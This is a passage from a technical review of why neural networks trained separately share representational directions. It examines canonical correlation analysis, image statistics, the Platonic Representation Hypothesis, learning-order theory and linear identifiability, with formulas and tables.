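*r*ᵢ² = *u*ᵢ₁²ρ₁² + *u*ᵢ₂²ρ₂² + …,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the canonical correlations, and *u*ᵢ₁ is the correlation between the component and A's first canonical direction. The squares *u*ᵢ₁², *u*ᵢ₂² and so on add up to 1, so *r*ᵢ² is a weighted average of squared canonical correlations.

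A principal component with a score near 1 must therefore lie almost entirely within the subspace of strongly shared directions. Chen and Bonner's findings about what such components represent should also apply to that subspace, though only approximately, because they used all layers at once, ridge regression and a limited number of images. The findings don't necessarily apply to any single canonical direction, because directions with nearly equal correlations can mix.

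Low scores are harder to interpret, because components that each score low can together contain a direction that both networks share perfectly. The squared scores of all A's components add up to the same total as the squared canonical correlations. If 100 components each score 0.1, that total is 1, which is enough for one perfectly shared direction. CCA would find such a direction, but if the components were scored one at a time, all 100 would look almost unshared.

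The similarity components differ more from canonical directions. The exponential formula and the requirement that weights not be negative make them nonlinear functions of the activations, so they are not weighted sums of neurons. They also depend on distances between images. Stretching a layer's activations changes these distances but not the canonical correlations, so two models could share a subspace perfectly and still have different similarity components.

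A direct test would use CCA to fit directions for pairs of these models on photos of some kinds of object, then compute category consistency on photos of the other kinds. If shared directions represent object categories, groups of directions with high canonical correlations should have higher category consistency than groups with low ones, even when the groups have equal variance.

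## Explanation from the structure of the data

Networks that differ only in their random seed receive the same inputs, so the inputs may determine which directions they share. These could be the directions along which the inputs vary most, or the patterns that recur most regularly. Researchers can measure both variation and regularity in the inputs before training any network, so the explanation isn't circular.

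### Agreement between random layers

Variance in the inputs can make layers agree even without training. In a layer with no nonlinear step, each of the *k* neurons computes a weighted sum of *d* input numbers, such as pixels. If the weights are random and *k* is at least *d*, the activations give enough equations to solve for the whole input. A second such layer with different random weights also preserves the whole input, so either layer's activations determine the other's. CCA therefore finds *d* canonical correlations of 1.

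A layer with fewer neurons than inputs has to lose some information, and it mostly loses low-variance directions. Suppose the principal components of the inputs have variances σ₁², σ₂² and so on. Each neuron adds up all the components with random weights, so the largest components dominate its output. For large layers, the share of the *i*-th component's variance that linear regression can recover from all *k* neurons is approximately

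*R*ᵢ² = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + κ),

where κ is the number that makes the shares add up to *k*. If we estimate the same component from two such layers, the two estimates have a correlation of about *R*ᵢ² with each other.

For example, let the input have 10 strong components with variance 100 and 990 weak ones with variance 1. The correlation between the two layers' estimates depends on the width of the layers:

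| Neurons in each layer | Strong component | Weak component |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

If two networks share mainly high-variance directions, the reason may simply be that both have limited room.

### What nonlinear steps change

A layer with a ReLU also contains functions of the input that no weighted sum of pixels can produce. Suppose the input is a single number *x*, distributed symmetrically around zero. A neuron outputs a multiple of ReLU(*x*) if its weight is positive and a multiple of ReLU(−*x*) if its weight is negative. Any layer with both kinds of neuron contains *x* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) and |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Two such layers with random weights therefore share |*x*| perfectly, although it is uncorrelated with *x*.

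With more inputs, and with neurons that switch on at different thresholds, the number of such functions is unlimited. No finite layer can preserve them all, so every nonlinear layer is narrow in the sense of the example. The formula still holds roughly if σᵢ² is the variance that the *i*-th function would have in a very wide random layer of the same design. Smooth functions of the input usually have the highest variance. But σᵢ² now depends on the network's design as well as the data, so pixel variances alone no longer predict which directions two layers will share.

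The random-layer argument explains why untrained networks agree at all, but not which directions trained networks share, because those differ strongly from the ones untrained networks share, as Mahner and colleagues found.

### Weights learned from different photographs

If the statistics of natural photographs determine what networks learn, networks trained on different photographs should learn similar directions. Guth and Ménard (2024) tested this in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* by comparing the weights of trained image classifiers instead of their activations. They used the VGG design, a plain stack of convolutional layers.

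A convolutional filter has a weight for each position in a small patch and each channel, where a channel is the output of one filter in the previous layer. Guth and Ménard first ignored the channels and computed the principal components of the filters' spatial patterns. They found almost the same set of patterns in every layer after the first, in filters 3, 5 and 7 positions wide, and in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The patterns appeared even when the ImageNet photos had random labels, which destroy the relationship between image and class but leave the images unchanged. This result fits the data explanation well. However, all the networks had a similar design and were trained on natural photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether images with different statistics would produce different patterns.

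Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial filters and trained only the weights that combine channels. To compare these weights between two networks, they rotated one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, and applied the same rotation to the weights that act on them. They then computed the covariance matrix of a layer's weights across its neurons. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in the previous layer that the neurons collectively respond to most strongly. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, almost all the accuracy came from the range of eigenvectors in which the networks matched.

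Their score for the similarity of two networks is

*S* = (*c* − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀),

where *c* measures how similar the two covariance matrices are. The baseline *c*₀ is the similarity between one matrix and a randomly rotated copy of itself, and *c*₁ is its similarity to a version re-estimated from the same number of simulated neurons. A score of 0 means no more agreement than after a random rotation, and 1 is the highest score one can expect with so few neurons.

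Networks trained on different photographs had similar eigenvectors over many layers, even when the training sets were two groups of 100 ImageNet classes with no overlap. The similarity faded in the deeper layers, which Guth and Ménard expected because those layers have to specialise in particular classes.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. A network trained on ImageNet with the true labels had a similarity of only about 0.2 to one trained with random labels. But two networks trained with different sets of random labels agreed closely up to the fifth layer. All these networks were trained on the same images, so the images alone can't explain which channel directions they learned. Some of the difference could come from training time, since the networks with random labels trained four times as long.

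### Directions computed from images alone

In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built a network whose weights come directly from the statistics of images. They were testing efficient coding, the theory that the brain uses limited resources well when it represents natural inputs. They chose one of several interpretations of the theory, in which the most variable features receive the most resources.

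Each of the network's 11 layers first applies nine fixed filters, eight of which respond to edges at different angles and one to smooth variation. Passi and colleagues computed the principal components of the filter outputs over 10,000 ImageNet photos and used the largest ones as the layer's weights. The nonlinear step in each layer lets the next set of components capture more complex patterns. This procedure uses no labels or gradient descent. It also has no random starting point, so repeating it on the same images gives the same directions, apart from their signs.

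Early layers of this network respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise the directions in the last layer, Passi and colleagues showed participants 24 images from one extreme of a direction. Participants then chose the match from two other groups of images, one from the same extreme and one from the opposite extreme.

| Network | Correct choices |
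|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Principal components in every layer | 87% |
| Trained with labels on about a million images | 96% |

Building every layer from the data was therefore necessary. People also tended to recognise higher-variance directions faster (the correlation between variance rank and reaction time was 0.37).

The directions are also useful for classification. When Passi and colleagues froze the first five layers and trained the rest to recognise objects, accuracy fell relatively little. It fell much more when the five frozen layers were random. But they found that training with labels was still necessary for strong classification, and that it improved predictions of brain activity from the sixth layer onwards in networks given only 1,000 images.

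Image statistics can therefore produce directions that people recognise and that classifiers can use, particularly in early layers. Passi and colleagues did not test whether ordinary networks learn the same directions. A test could try to predict the shared directions of ordinary networks from the network built from principal components and from its untrained version. If the data explanation is right, the network built from principal components should predict them much better than the untrained one.

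### Sharing far down the variance spectrum

If limited room were the only reason for sharing directions, agreement should fade quickly among the low-variance ones in any system that can represent only a few. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked for where agreement fades in people. They used fMRI recordings of people viewing photographs of natural scenes, including 766 images that every participant had seen at least twice. A direction here is a weighted sum of the activity at many points in the brain.

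For each pair of people, they rotated one person's activity to match the other's on some of the images. On the remaining images, they measured how much the activity along each matched direction varied together. They then compared this with the variation that was repeatable within each person:

*r*ₖ = *C*ₖ(*X*, *Y*) / √(*C*ₖ(*X*, *X*) × *C*ₖ(*Y*, *Y*)),

where *C*ₖ(*X*, *Y*) is the covariance between persons *X* and *Y* along the direction of rank *k*, and *C*ₖ(*X*, *X*) is the covariance between repeated viewings by the same person. Both use held-out images, so unrelated activity gives an average of zero. Gauthaman and colleagues also averaged over groups of neighbouring ranks, which makes agreement detectable even when it is too weak to see in a single direction.

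Covariance between people fell steadily with rank *k*, roughly as *k*^(−1.5), and remained detectable over slightly more than two orders of magnitude of rank. When Gauthaman and colleagues aligned the brains only by anatomy, they detected about ten shared dimensions. Both results come from the same recordings, so researchers using a cruder alignment method could easily conclude that people share only a few directions.

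The results rule out the idea that human visual cortices share only a few high-variance directions. Variance could still matter, because activity specific to each person gradually became more prominent at higher ranks. In the random-layer example, widening the layers also makes them share weak components, and the brain has far more neurons than any of those layers.

This is only suggestive evidence about artificial networks. People have similar anatomy and years of similar visual experience, so two people differ in other ways than two training runs with different seeds. But the method of Gauthaman and colleagues could be applied to networks by grouping the many principal components that scored near zero in Chen and Bonner's study, which might reveal weak agreement among them.

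### Convergence on the structure of the world

A more ambitious version of the data explanation applies to networks trained on entirely different data, such as photographs and text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such networks converge on a shared representation as they become larger and more capable, because all their data come from the same world. The paper compares this representation to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

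They make the hypothesis precise with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ).

If two colours each make up 10% of pixels, they should occur side by side in 1% of pairs by chance. If they do so in 2%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 2, or about 0.69. Huh and colleagues consider contrastive models that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from randomly paired ones. Under idealised conditions, the similarity such a model assigns to two observations equals their PMI plus a constant.

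The next step is to assume that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one piece of text. Events then occur together equally often in both kinds of data, so the PMI values are the same and the two models learn the same similarities. Two representations whose similarities are the same, apart from a constant, differ only by a rotation, so in this idealised world the two models would share every direction.

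Real images and captions don't correspond this neatly. Huh and colleagues mention that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech. But they also estimated PMI from how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10, and used it to arrange the colours. The result roughly resembled both the arrangement derived from language models and the way people perceive colour differences.

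### Shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues measured whether two models place the same inputs near each other. For each input, they found its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and computed

overlap = (number of neighbours in common) / *k*,

then averaged over all inputs. They used *k* = 10. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more of 19 classification tasks had more neighbours in common with each other.

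Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest overlap was only 0.16, or about 1.6 of every ten neighbours. For unrelated models, the expected overlap between any single pair of layers is about 10/1,023, or 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement. On a separate set of images, longer and more detailed captions increased the overlap, which fits their view that two models can agree only on information that both inputs contain.

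Two networks can give images nearly the same neighbours without fully sharing any direction. If one network arranges images evenly along a line and another arranges them in the same order around an almost closed circle, nearly every image keeps its neighbours, but the highest canonical correlation between the two networks is only about 0.78. Two networks can also share a direction perfectly but have few neighbours in common, if that direction contributes little to the distances in one of them.

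### How much convergence survives correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Wide layers and searches over many layers inflate similarity scores, so the researchers corrected for both and then checked how strongly each measure of similarity still rose with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
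|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

SVCCA, the measure most closely related to shared directions, also lost its upward trend. Neighbour overlap barely changed because its chance value depends on *k* and the number of inputs, not on the number of neurons. Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby inputs. It showed no agreement after correction, so the models seem to place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. Their revised claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the geometry of the whole representation.

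The lack of a trend in SVCCA is fairly weak evidence that better models don't share more directions. The comparison used only 1,024 inputs, and some layers had up to eight times that many neurons, which makes a modest number of shared directions hard to distinguish from chance. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are also well above zero, although Gröger and colleagues see no systematic increase in the corrected CKA scores.

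Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend with CKA and relied on neighbour overlap for this reason, so the correction doesn't undermine their main evidence. Gröger and colleagues say their work refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university where most of them work, quotes Brbić as calling the original team's response "very constructive".

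Other replies concern what the neighbour results can support. Shi and colleagues point out that neighbour overlap, the main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, is one of the weakest kinds of agreement, although the hypothesis claims one of the strictest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus about what the models are supposed to converge on.

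Two replies raise philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align across kinds of data but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations, and that similarity alone doesn't establish what a model represents.

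The main weakness of using existing models to explain shared directions is that larger models usually also train on more data and more tasks. Even if their representations converge, comparing them can't show that the structure of the data is the cause.

### Changing the data

The data explanation makes different predictions depending on whether variance or regularity is what matters. If a pattern appears with strength *h* in a fraction *p* of images and is otherwise absent, its variance is

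*p*(1 − *p*)*h*².

A pattern that appears at strength 1 in half of all images has a variance of 0.25, about the same as one that appears at strength 5 in 1% of images. Networks should share the two patterns equally reliably if variance determines sharing, but should share the first more reliably if regularity does.

The random-layer formula also predicts how much agreement should change when the variance of the data changes. With 100 neurons in the earlier example, raising the variance of one weak component from 1 to 10 should increase the correlation between the two layers' estimates from 0.09 to about 0.50. Whitening the inputs should remove the advantage of the strong components. Training may change these numbers, but if variance in the data is the main cause of sharing, agreement between trained networks should at least rise or fall as the formula predicts.

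In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of visual features and measured networks' sensitivity to them, defined as the squared size of the change in a layer's activations when a feature changes slightly. In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, sensitivity to hue was highest around the most common hues. When they shifted every hue in the training images by 90° around the colour wheel and trained a new network, the pattern of sensitivity shifted too.

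The results for edges were less clear. Networks trained on ordinary photos were most sensitive around horizontal and vertical edges, which are the most common, while networks with random weights did not show this pattern. After training on photos rotated by 45°, networks became more sensitive to diagonal edges but kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones. Benjamin and colleagues traced part of this remaining sensitivity to the way some networks combine neighbouring positions on a rectangular grid, so it depends on the network's design as well as the data.

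These experiments show that image statistics influence what a network represents most strongly, but they don't measure agreement between networks. A network can be more sensitive to a feature only because it represents that feature on a larger scale, and CCA ignores scale. Shifting the hues also changes how common and how useful each colour is. If green is common and helps to identify animals that live on grass, the colour that replaces it is just as common and helpful.

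Researchers could separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from that of its usefulness by adding a faint pattern to randomly chosen photos, so that it is unrelated to their class. They would train several networks with the pattern in 1% of photos and several with it in 50%, then compare how well the networks in each group predict one another's response to it on the same new photos. Untrained networks would show how much of that agreement arises without training. If the trained networks agreed more closely when the pattern was common, its usefulness for classification couldn't explain the difference.

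## Explanation from training and the task

Guth and Ménard's experiment with random labels showed that the images alone can't explain what networks share. The way networks train may explain part of it. If training adds directions in a fixed order, networks with different seeds will learn the same ones first. The task may explain another part, because only some sets of directions can produce the right outputs. These explanations overlap, since the task helps determine the order, but they lead to different predictions about what happens if we change the training procedure and keep the task the same.

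### The order of learning

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how a linear network with one hidden layer learns when its inputs are whitened. A singular value decomposition, the same factorisation that CCA uses, splits the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into modes. Each mode pairs a direction in the inputs with a direction in the outputs, and its strength *s* measures how strongly the two vary together. If the task is to list the properties of living things, the mode that separates animals from plants is stronger than the mode that separates two kinds of finch, because animals and plants differ in more properties.

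To use a mode, the network needs a weight that carries it into the hidden layer and another that carries it out. The product of the two, *a*, is the mode's current strength in the network. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so a mode with tiny weights grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as *a* approaches *s*. If the two weights start out equal,

*T* × d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*),

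where *T* is a time constant that is inversely proportional to the learning rate, the size of each training step. A mode that starts at *a*₀ reaches half its strength at time

*t* = (*T*/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1).

With *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode with *s* = 4 takes about 1.0*T* and a mode with *s* = 1 takes about 3.5*T*. The table shows how much of its full strength each mode has reached at different times.

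| Time | Mode with *s* = 4 | Mode with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1*T* | 43% | 1% |
| 2*T* | 100% | 5% |
| 3*T* | 100% | 29% |
| 4*T* | 100% | 75% |
| 5*T* | 100% | 96% |

If we stop several networks at 2*T*, they will all have learned the strong mode but barely begun to learn the weak one. This might be why some of the directions that Morcos and colleagues tracked settled early and stayed stable.

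The formula assumes a starting point at which the modes don't interfere with each other. Saxe and colleagues checked it against simulated networks that learned 1,000 features of each of 32 items. They generated the data from a branching tree so that related items had similar features. Linear networks with small random starting weights roughly followed the predicted curves, with some delay because the modes compete. A network with a nonlinear step did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

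The strength of a mode also determines its variance in the hidden layer. If the incoming and outgoing weights are equal, each is √*a*, so the hidden activity along the mode has variance *a*, which ends up equal to *s*. In this model, high variance and early learning therefore both result from the mode's strength, which can be computed from the inputs and labels before training any network. Input variance can't be the cause, because whitening has made it equal in every direction.

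Two networks can share a mode, as measured by CCA, long before it reaches full strength, because CCA ignores scale. Suppose a hidden layer has 100 neurons and 1,000 input directions, only the two directions in the table matter for the task, and the other 998 keep their random starting weights. The formula for random layers in the previous section gives a correlation of only about 0.10 between the two networks' estimates of any input direction before training. At 2*T*, the correlation is nearly 1 for the strong mode and about 0.85 for the weak one. The weak mode would barely affect CKA, because its variance is only about 1% of the strong mode's.

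If the hidden layer is wide enough and training continues for long enough, every network learns every mode, and the order no longer affects which modes they share. If the layer is too narrow to hold every mode, the difference in strength has a lasting effect, because the only stable outcome is for the network to keep the strongest modes. A network with a single hidden neuron could in principle settle on the *s* = 1 mode alone, but the slightest disturbance would move it towards the *s* = 4 mode. Narrow linear networks with different seeds should therefore all end up with the same subspace.

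### Learning in steps without labels

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* that self-supervised networks learn in a similar order. They studied Barlow Twins, a method that trains a network to produce the same output for two altered versions of each image, such as two different crops, while keeping the dimensions of the output uncorrelated. A simplified linear version of this network learns one direction at a time.

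Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a blog post about the paper, explains that the order in which the network learns patterns depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix of correlations between the features of one version of an image and those of the other. A pattern has a high eigenvalue if it varies a lot from image to image but survives the alterations. The choice of alterations therefore plays the role of the task. If cropping destroys a pattern, the network will learn it late or not at all, however much it varies.

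The steps also appeared in ResNet-50, a standard image network, when it was trained with Barlow Twins, SimCLR or VICReg. The training error fell in distinct steps, and at each one another dimension of the output began to vary. The researchers started from smaller weights than usual and used a small learning rate to make the steps clearer, so ordinary training may blur them. The first few directions sometimes represented simple properties, such as the image's average hue or saturation.

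In a preliminary comparison, the three methods learned similar outputs, which also matched the theory's predictions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that one can predict the directions before training, because the predictions used the neural tangent kernel of the trained network. This kernel is a table of how similarly the network's outputs for different inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The measurements also follow the dimensions of the output, so they don't show whether hidden layers learn in the same way.

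### Where the linear account stops

How closely the theory applies to ordinary networks depends partly on how far their weights move during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes two regimes. In the "lazy" regime, very wide networks change their outputs through tiny adjustments to a huge number of weights, and their hidden-layer activations barely change. In the "rich" regime, the hidden layers change substantially and adapt to the data and the task.

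If two networks train in the lazy regime, their hidden layers must have shared any common directions almost as well before training as after. The theory of lazy networks therefore can't explain why trained hidden layers agree more than untrained ones, though it can predict the order in which lazy networks learn different parts of the output.

The overview illustrates the difference with a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its weights grow and gather around the directions of those three neurons. When the multiplier is 30, the weights hardly move, although the error still falls. The data and the task are the same in both cases, so a detail of the training setup can determine whether a network's neurons converge on particular directions.

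Saxe's linear networks learn in their hidden layers, but they can only represent weighted sums of the inputs. Small starting weights, greater depth and penalties on large weights all strengthen the tendency to learn strong modes first. Researchers have solved several nonlinear models, but each covers only part of what ordinary networks do, and according to the overview, no unified theory has emerged.

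### What equal outputs imply

In the Taskonomy comparison, the type of task accounted for much of the variation in how universal a network's components were, but this doesn't explain how a task could determine them. Linear identifiability offers one explanation for the last hidden layer. Roeder and colleagues (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that it applies to a large family of models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, give a version of the theorem for models that assign a probability to each possible label *y* of an input *x*:

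*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)),

where *f*(*x*) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, *g*(*y*) is a list of weights for the label, and the sum runs over all labels *y*′. Ordinary image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next words or parts of words.

Choose one label *y*₀ as a reference. The denominator is the same for all labels, so it cancels when we divide one probability by another:

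log(*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y*₀ | *x*)) = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)).

Let *M* be the number of neurons in the layer. Pick *M* labels whose differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix *L*. The *M* log ratios for an input are then *Lᵀf*(*x*). If a second model has activations *f*′ and a corresponding matrix *L*′, and gives exactly the same probabilities, its log ratios must be the same too:

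*Lᵀf*(*x*) = *L*′*ᵀf*′(*x*), so *f*(*x*) = (*Lᵀ*)⁻¹*L*′*ᵀf*′(*x*).

The first model's activations are therefore a linear function of the second's. This function is invertible if the inputs vary enough for the first model's activations to span all *M* dimensions.

All canonical correlations between the two layers are then 1, so every direction in either layer has an exact match in the other, and none is shared better than the rest. When all these conditions hold, the task explains the agreement without reference to training. Real networks do share some directions better than others, and the theorem suggests this may be because their outputs differ, they have too few labels, or we are comparing earlier layers.

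Image classifiers commonly have too few labels to guarantee that networks share every direction in the last hidden layer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so only nine independent differences between them. In a last hidden layer of 64 neurons, equal outputs guarantee at most nine shared directions, and the other 55 dimensions may differ between networks. This fits the earlier finding that only about ten large components of such a layer kept their direction across networks. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens, far more than the dimensions of its last layer, so its labels can easily be varied enough to cover all of those dimensions.

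Roeder and colleagues found that the representations of real models came closer to being linear transformations of one another as the models and data set grew. One would expect this trend if better-trained models have more similar outputs, but the theorem applies only when the outputs are exactly equal.

### Nearly equal outputs

Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly equal outputs while their activations are far from any linear match. They measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. The mismatch can occur however small this divergence is.

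This is because the theorem depends on log ratios, which can differ greatly even when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 99.99% for the same photo. The first gives "dog" a probability of one in ten thousand and "truck" one in a billion, and the second swaps these two values. The KL divergence for this photo is only about 0.001, but the log ratio of "dog" to "truck" is 11.5 in the first model and −11.5 in the second, so *f*(*x*) can differ completely.

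In simulations, Nielsen and colleagues increased the probability that pairs of models assigned to their top answers. The divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001. Training to a very low error therefore doesn't guarantee similar activations. Once a model assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer, the error hardly depends on how it ranks the wrong ones.

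They also found dissimilar activations in networks trained on CIFAR-10. These networks had only two neurons in the last hidden layer, so the classes formed clusters in a plane. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55, although the test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18). This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply similar activations. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't nearly equal.

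Forcing ten classes into two dimensions probably makes the problem worse. The overview of deep learning theory reports that, late in training, the last hidden layer of many classifiers reaches "neural collapse", in which the activations for each class gather around a single point and these points are all equally far apart. With ten classes, this arrangement needs at least nine dimensions. Swapping two classes only rotates or reflects the arrangement, which a linear map can undo. Networks that reach neural collapse should therefore have matching class directions, up to a linear map, even if they rank the wrong answers differently at first.

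Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between outputs that does account for unlikely labels. If this distance is ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the two layers is at most 2*M*ε. For the CIFAR-10 pair, ε was about 1.55 and *M* was 2, so the limit is 6.2. The measure never exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no information about these two networks. In experiments on an artificial task, wider networks had closer outputs by this distance and more similar activations, but this doesn't show which caused the other.

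### What the task leaves open

A task can require some directions and leave the rest unconstrained. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every hidden layer that lets a linear network with one hidden layer perform its task as well as possible. They divided the directions along which the inputs vary into those the task requires and those it doesn't.

Suppose two such networks give the same outputs, which vary along *r* independent directions. In both networks, the outputs are weighted sums of the hidden neurons, so CCA finds at least *r* correlations of 1. The hidden layers may also carry directions that the task doesn't need. The layers will share any of these that both happen to carry, like the blend of temperature and humidity in the stairway example. Otherwise, they will share only the *r* directions that the task requires.

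Braun and colleagues show how freely hidden activations can be arranged by choosing weights that place the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. The network still gives each item's correct place in a hierarchy. But the similarities between the items' activations look nothing like that hierarchy, so a method that compares tables of these similarities would miss what the network has in common with others. CCA would still find the task directions, because it is unaffected by the mixing and stretching that produced the elephant.

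Of these solutions, those with the smallest weights carry only the directions the task needs, but the task itself does not favour small weights. According to Braun and colleagues, a network must use such task-specific representations to be robust to noise in its weights, but not to be robust to noise in its inputs or to perform well on new data. Training may therefore have to determine which solution the network reaches. The overview mentions a proof that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random sample of the data, makes deep linear networks converge on similar representations.

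Earlier layers of nonlinear networks have even more freedom, as the stairway example showed. Nielsen and colleagues call identifiability for these layers an open problem, so the task explanation is currently strongest near the output.

### The same images with different labels

Morcos and colleagues tested how labels affect agreement by training five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with random ones. All five networks in the second group had the same random labels, which they could learn only by memorising the images. Both groups reached almost zero training error. The researchers then used projection-weighted CCA to compare the networks.

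In the early layers, networks trained on true labels were as similar to each other as networks trained on random labels were. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than those trained on random labels were. Morcos and colleagues attribute the early-layer similarity to features such as edge detectors, which any network may need. But without untrained networks for comparison, we can't tell how much of this similarity came from training.

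Networks trained on the same random labels were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on the true labels. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the task explanation, which predicts that learning the same labels for the same images makes networks more alike. The networks trained on the same random labels gave nearly identical final probabilities on the training images but not on new ones, so they had memorised the same answers in different ways.

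The task explanation is more plausible if labels produce shared directions only when they have a regular relationship to the images. The order of learning suggests a similar result, because true labels should give a few strong modes that every network learns early, while random labels should give many weak modes of similar strength, with no clear order. However, the linear theory doesn't fully predict what Morcos and colleagues found, because linear networks that learn the same random labels still end up with the same task directions. The experiment rules out the images as a complete explanation, but it fits both the training explanation and this version of the task explanation.

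In Guth and Ménard's experiment, by contrast, networks with random labels were much more similar to each other, at least up to the fifth layer, than to a network with true labels. Guth and Ménard compared weights, whereas Morcos and colleagues compared activations. Two layers could contain similar directions but pass them on with very different strengths, so both results could be right. The networks and training sets also differed.

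### The same task with different learning rates

Changing the learning rate separates the two explanations more cleanly than changing the labels, because the images and the task stay the same. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and learning rates, then compared their eighth layers. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate, and one cluster was very different from the other four. Networks within a cluster were similar despite having different seeds.

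If the task alone determined the directions in this layer, the learning rate shouldn't matter. In the linear theory, it matters only through *T*. A learning rate a quarter as high makes *T* four times as long, so when one network has fully learned the *s* = 4 mode, the slower one may have learned it to only about 1% of its full strength. But all 200 networks reached similar training errors, so this difference in speed doesn't explain the clusters well.

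The learning rate could also affect which solution a network finds. The overview describes evidence that high learning rates steer training towards solutions where small changes in the weights have less effect on the error. Such networks are robust to noise in their weights, and Braun and colleagues found that this robustness limits which representations a network can have. If this mechanism is at work, networks trained with high learning rates should share the most directions.

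Two clusters could contain the same directions and still be far apart if the variances differed, because projection weighting depends on variance. However, Morcos and colleagues found almost the same clusters without CCA when they grouped the networks by how well they generalised and how well they tolerated the deletion of filters. The learning rate therefore affected how the networks worked as well as their measured similarity.

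### Wider networks

Wider networks learn more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard width to seven times it, and compared random subsets of 128 filters from the final layer. As width increased, the CCA distance between trained networks fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. For untrained networks it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the added similarity came from training.

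The groups with the smallest distances also had the highest test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and distance. Morcos and colleagues suggest that agreement between networks could predict test accuracy without test data. But accuracy and distance both change with width, so they would be strongly correlated across widths even if neither affected the other. The correlation doesn't show that, among networks of the same width, the more accurate ones have more in common.

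This result fits every explanation so far. Wider layers have more room for weak directions from the data. A wider network also starts with more random neurons, so the overall course of its training depends less on the seed. And if wider networks come closer to the correct outputs, the task will constrain them more similarly. Morcos and colleagues also consider the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that large networks are more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights, so they may be more likely to arrive at similar solutions.

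### Making the task stricter

If the task determines what networks share, a stricter task should make them more similar. Adversarial training can test this because it also trains the network to correctly classify images altered to fool it. In 2022, Jones and colleagues proposed that networks trained this way learn nearly the same representation, regardless of their design or seed.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this with four measures of similarity and three image datasets. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the last hidden layers became more similar on all four measures as the networks became more robust. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, only the overlap between nearest neighbours showed a significant trend. A stricter task therefore doesn't reliably produce more similar layers.

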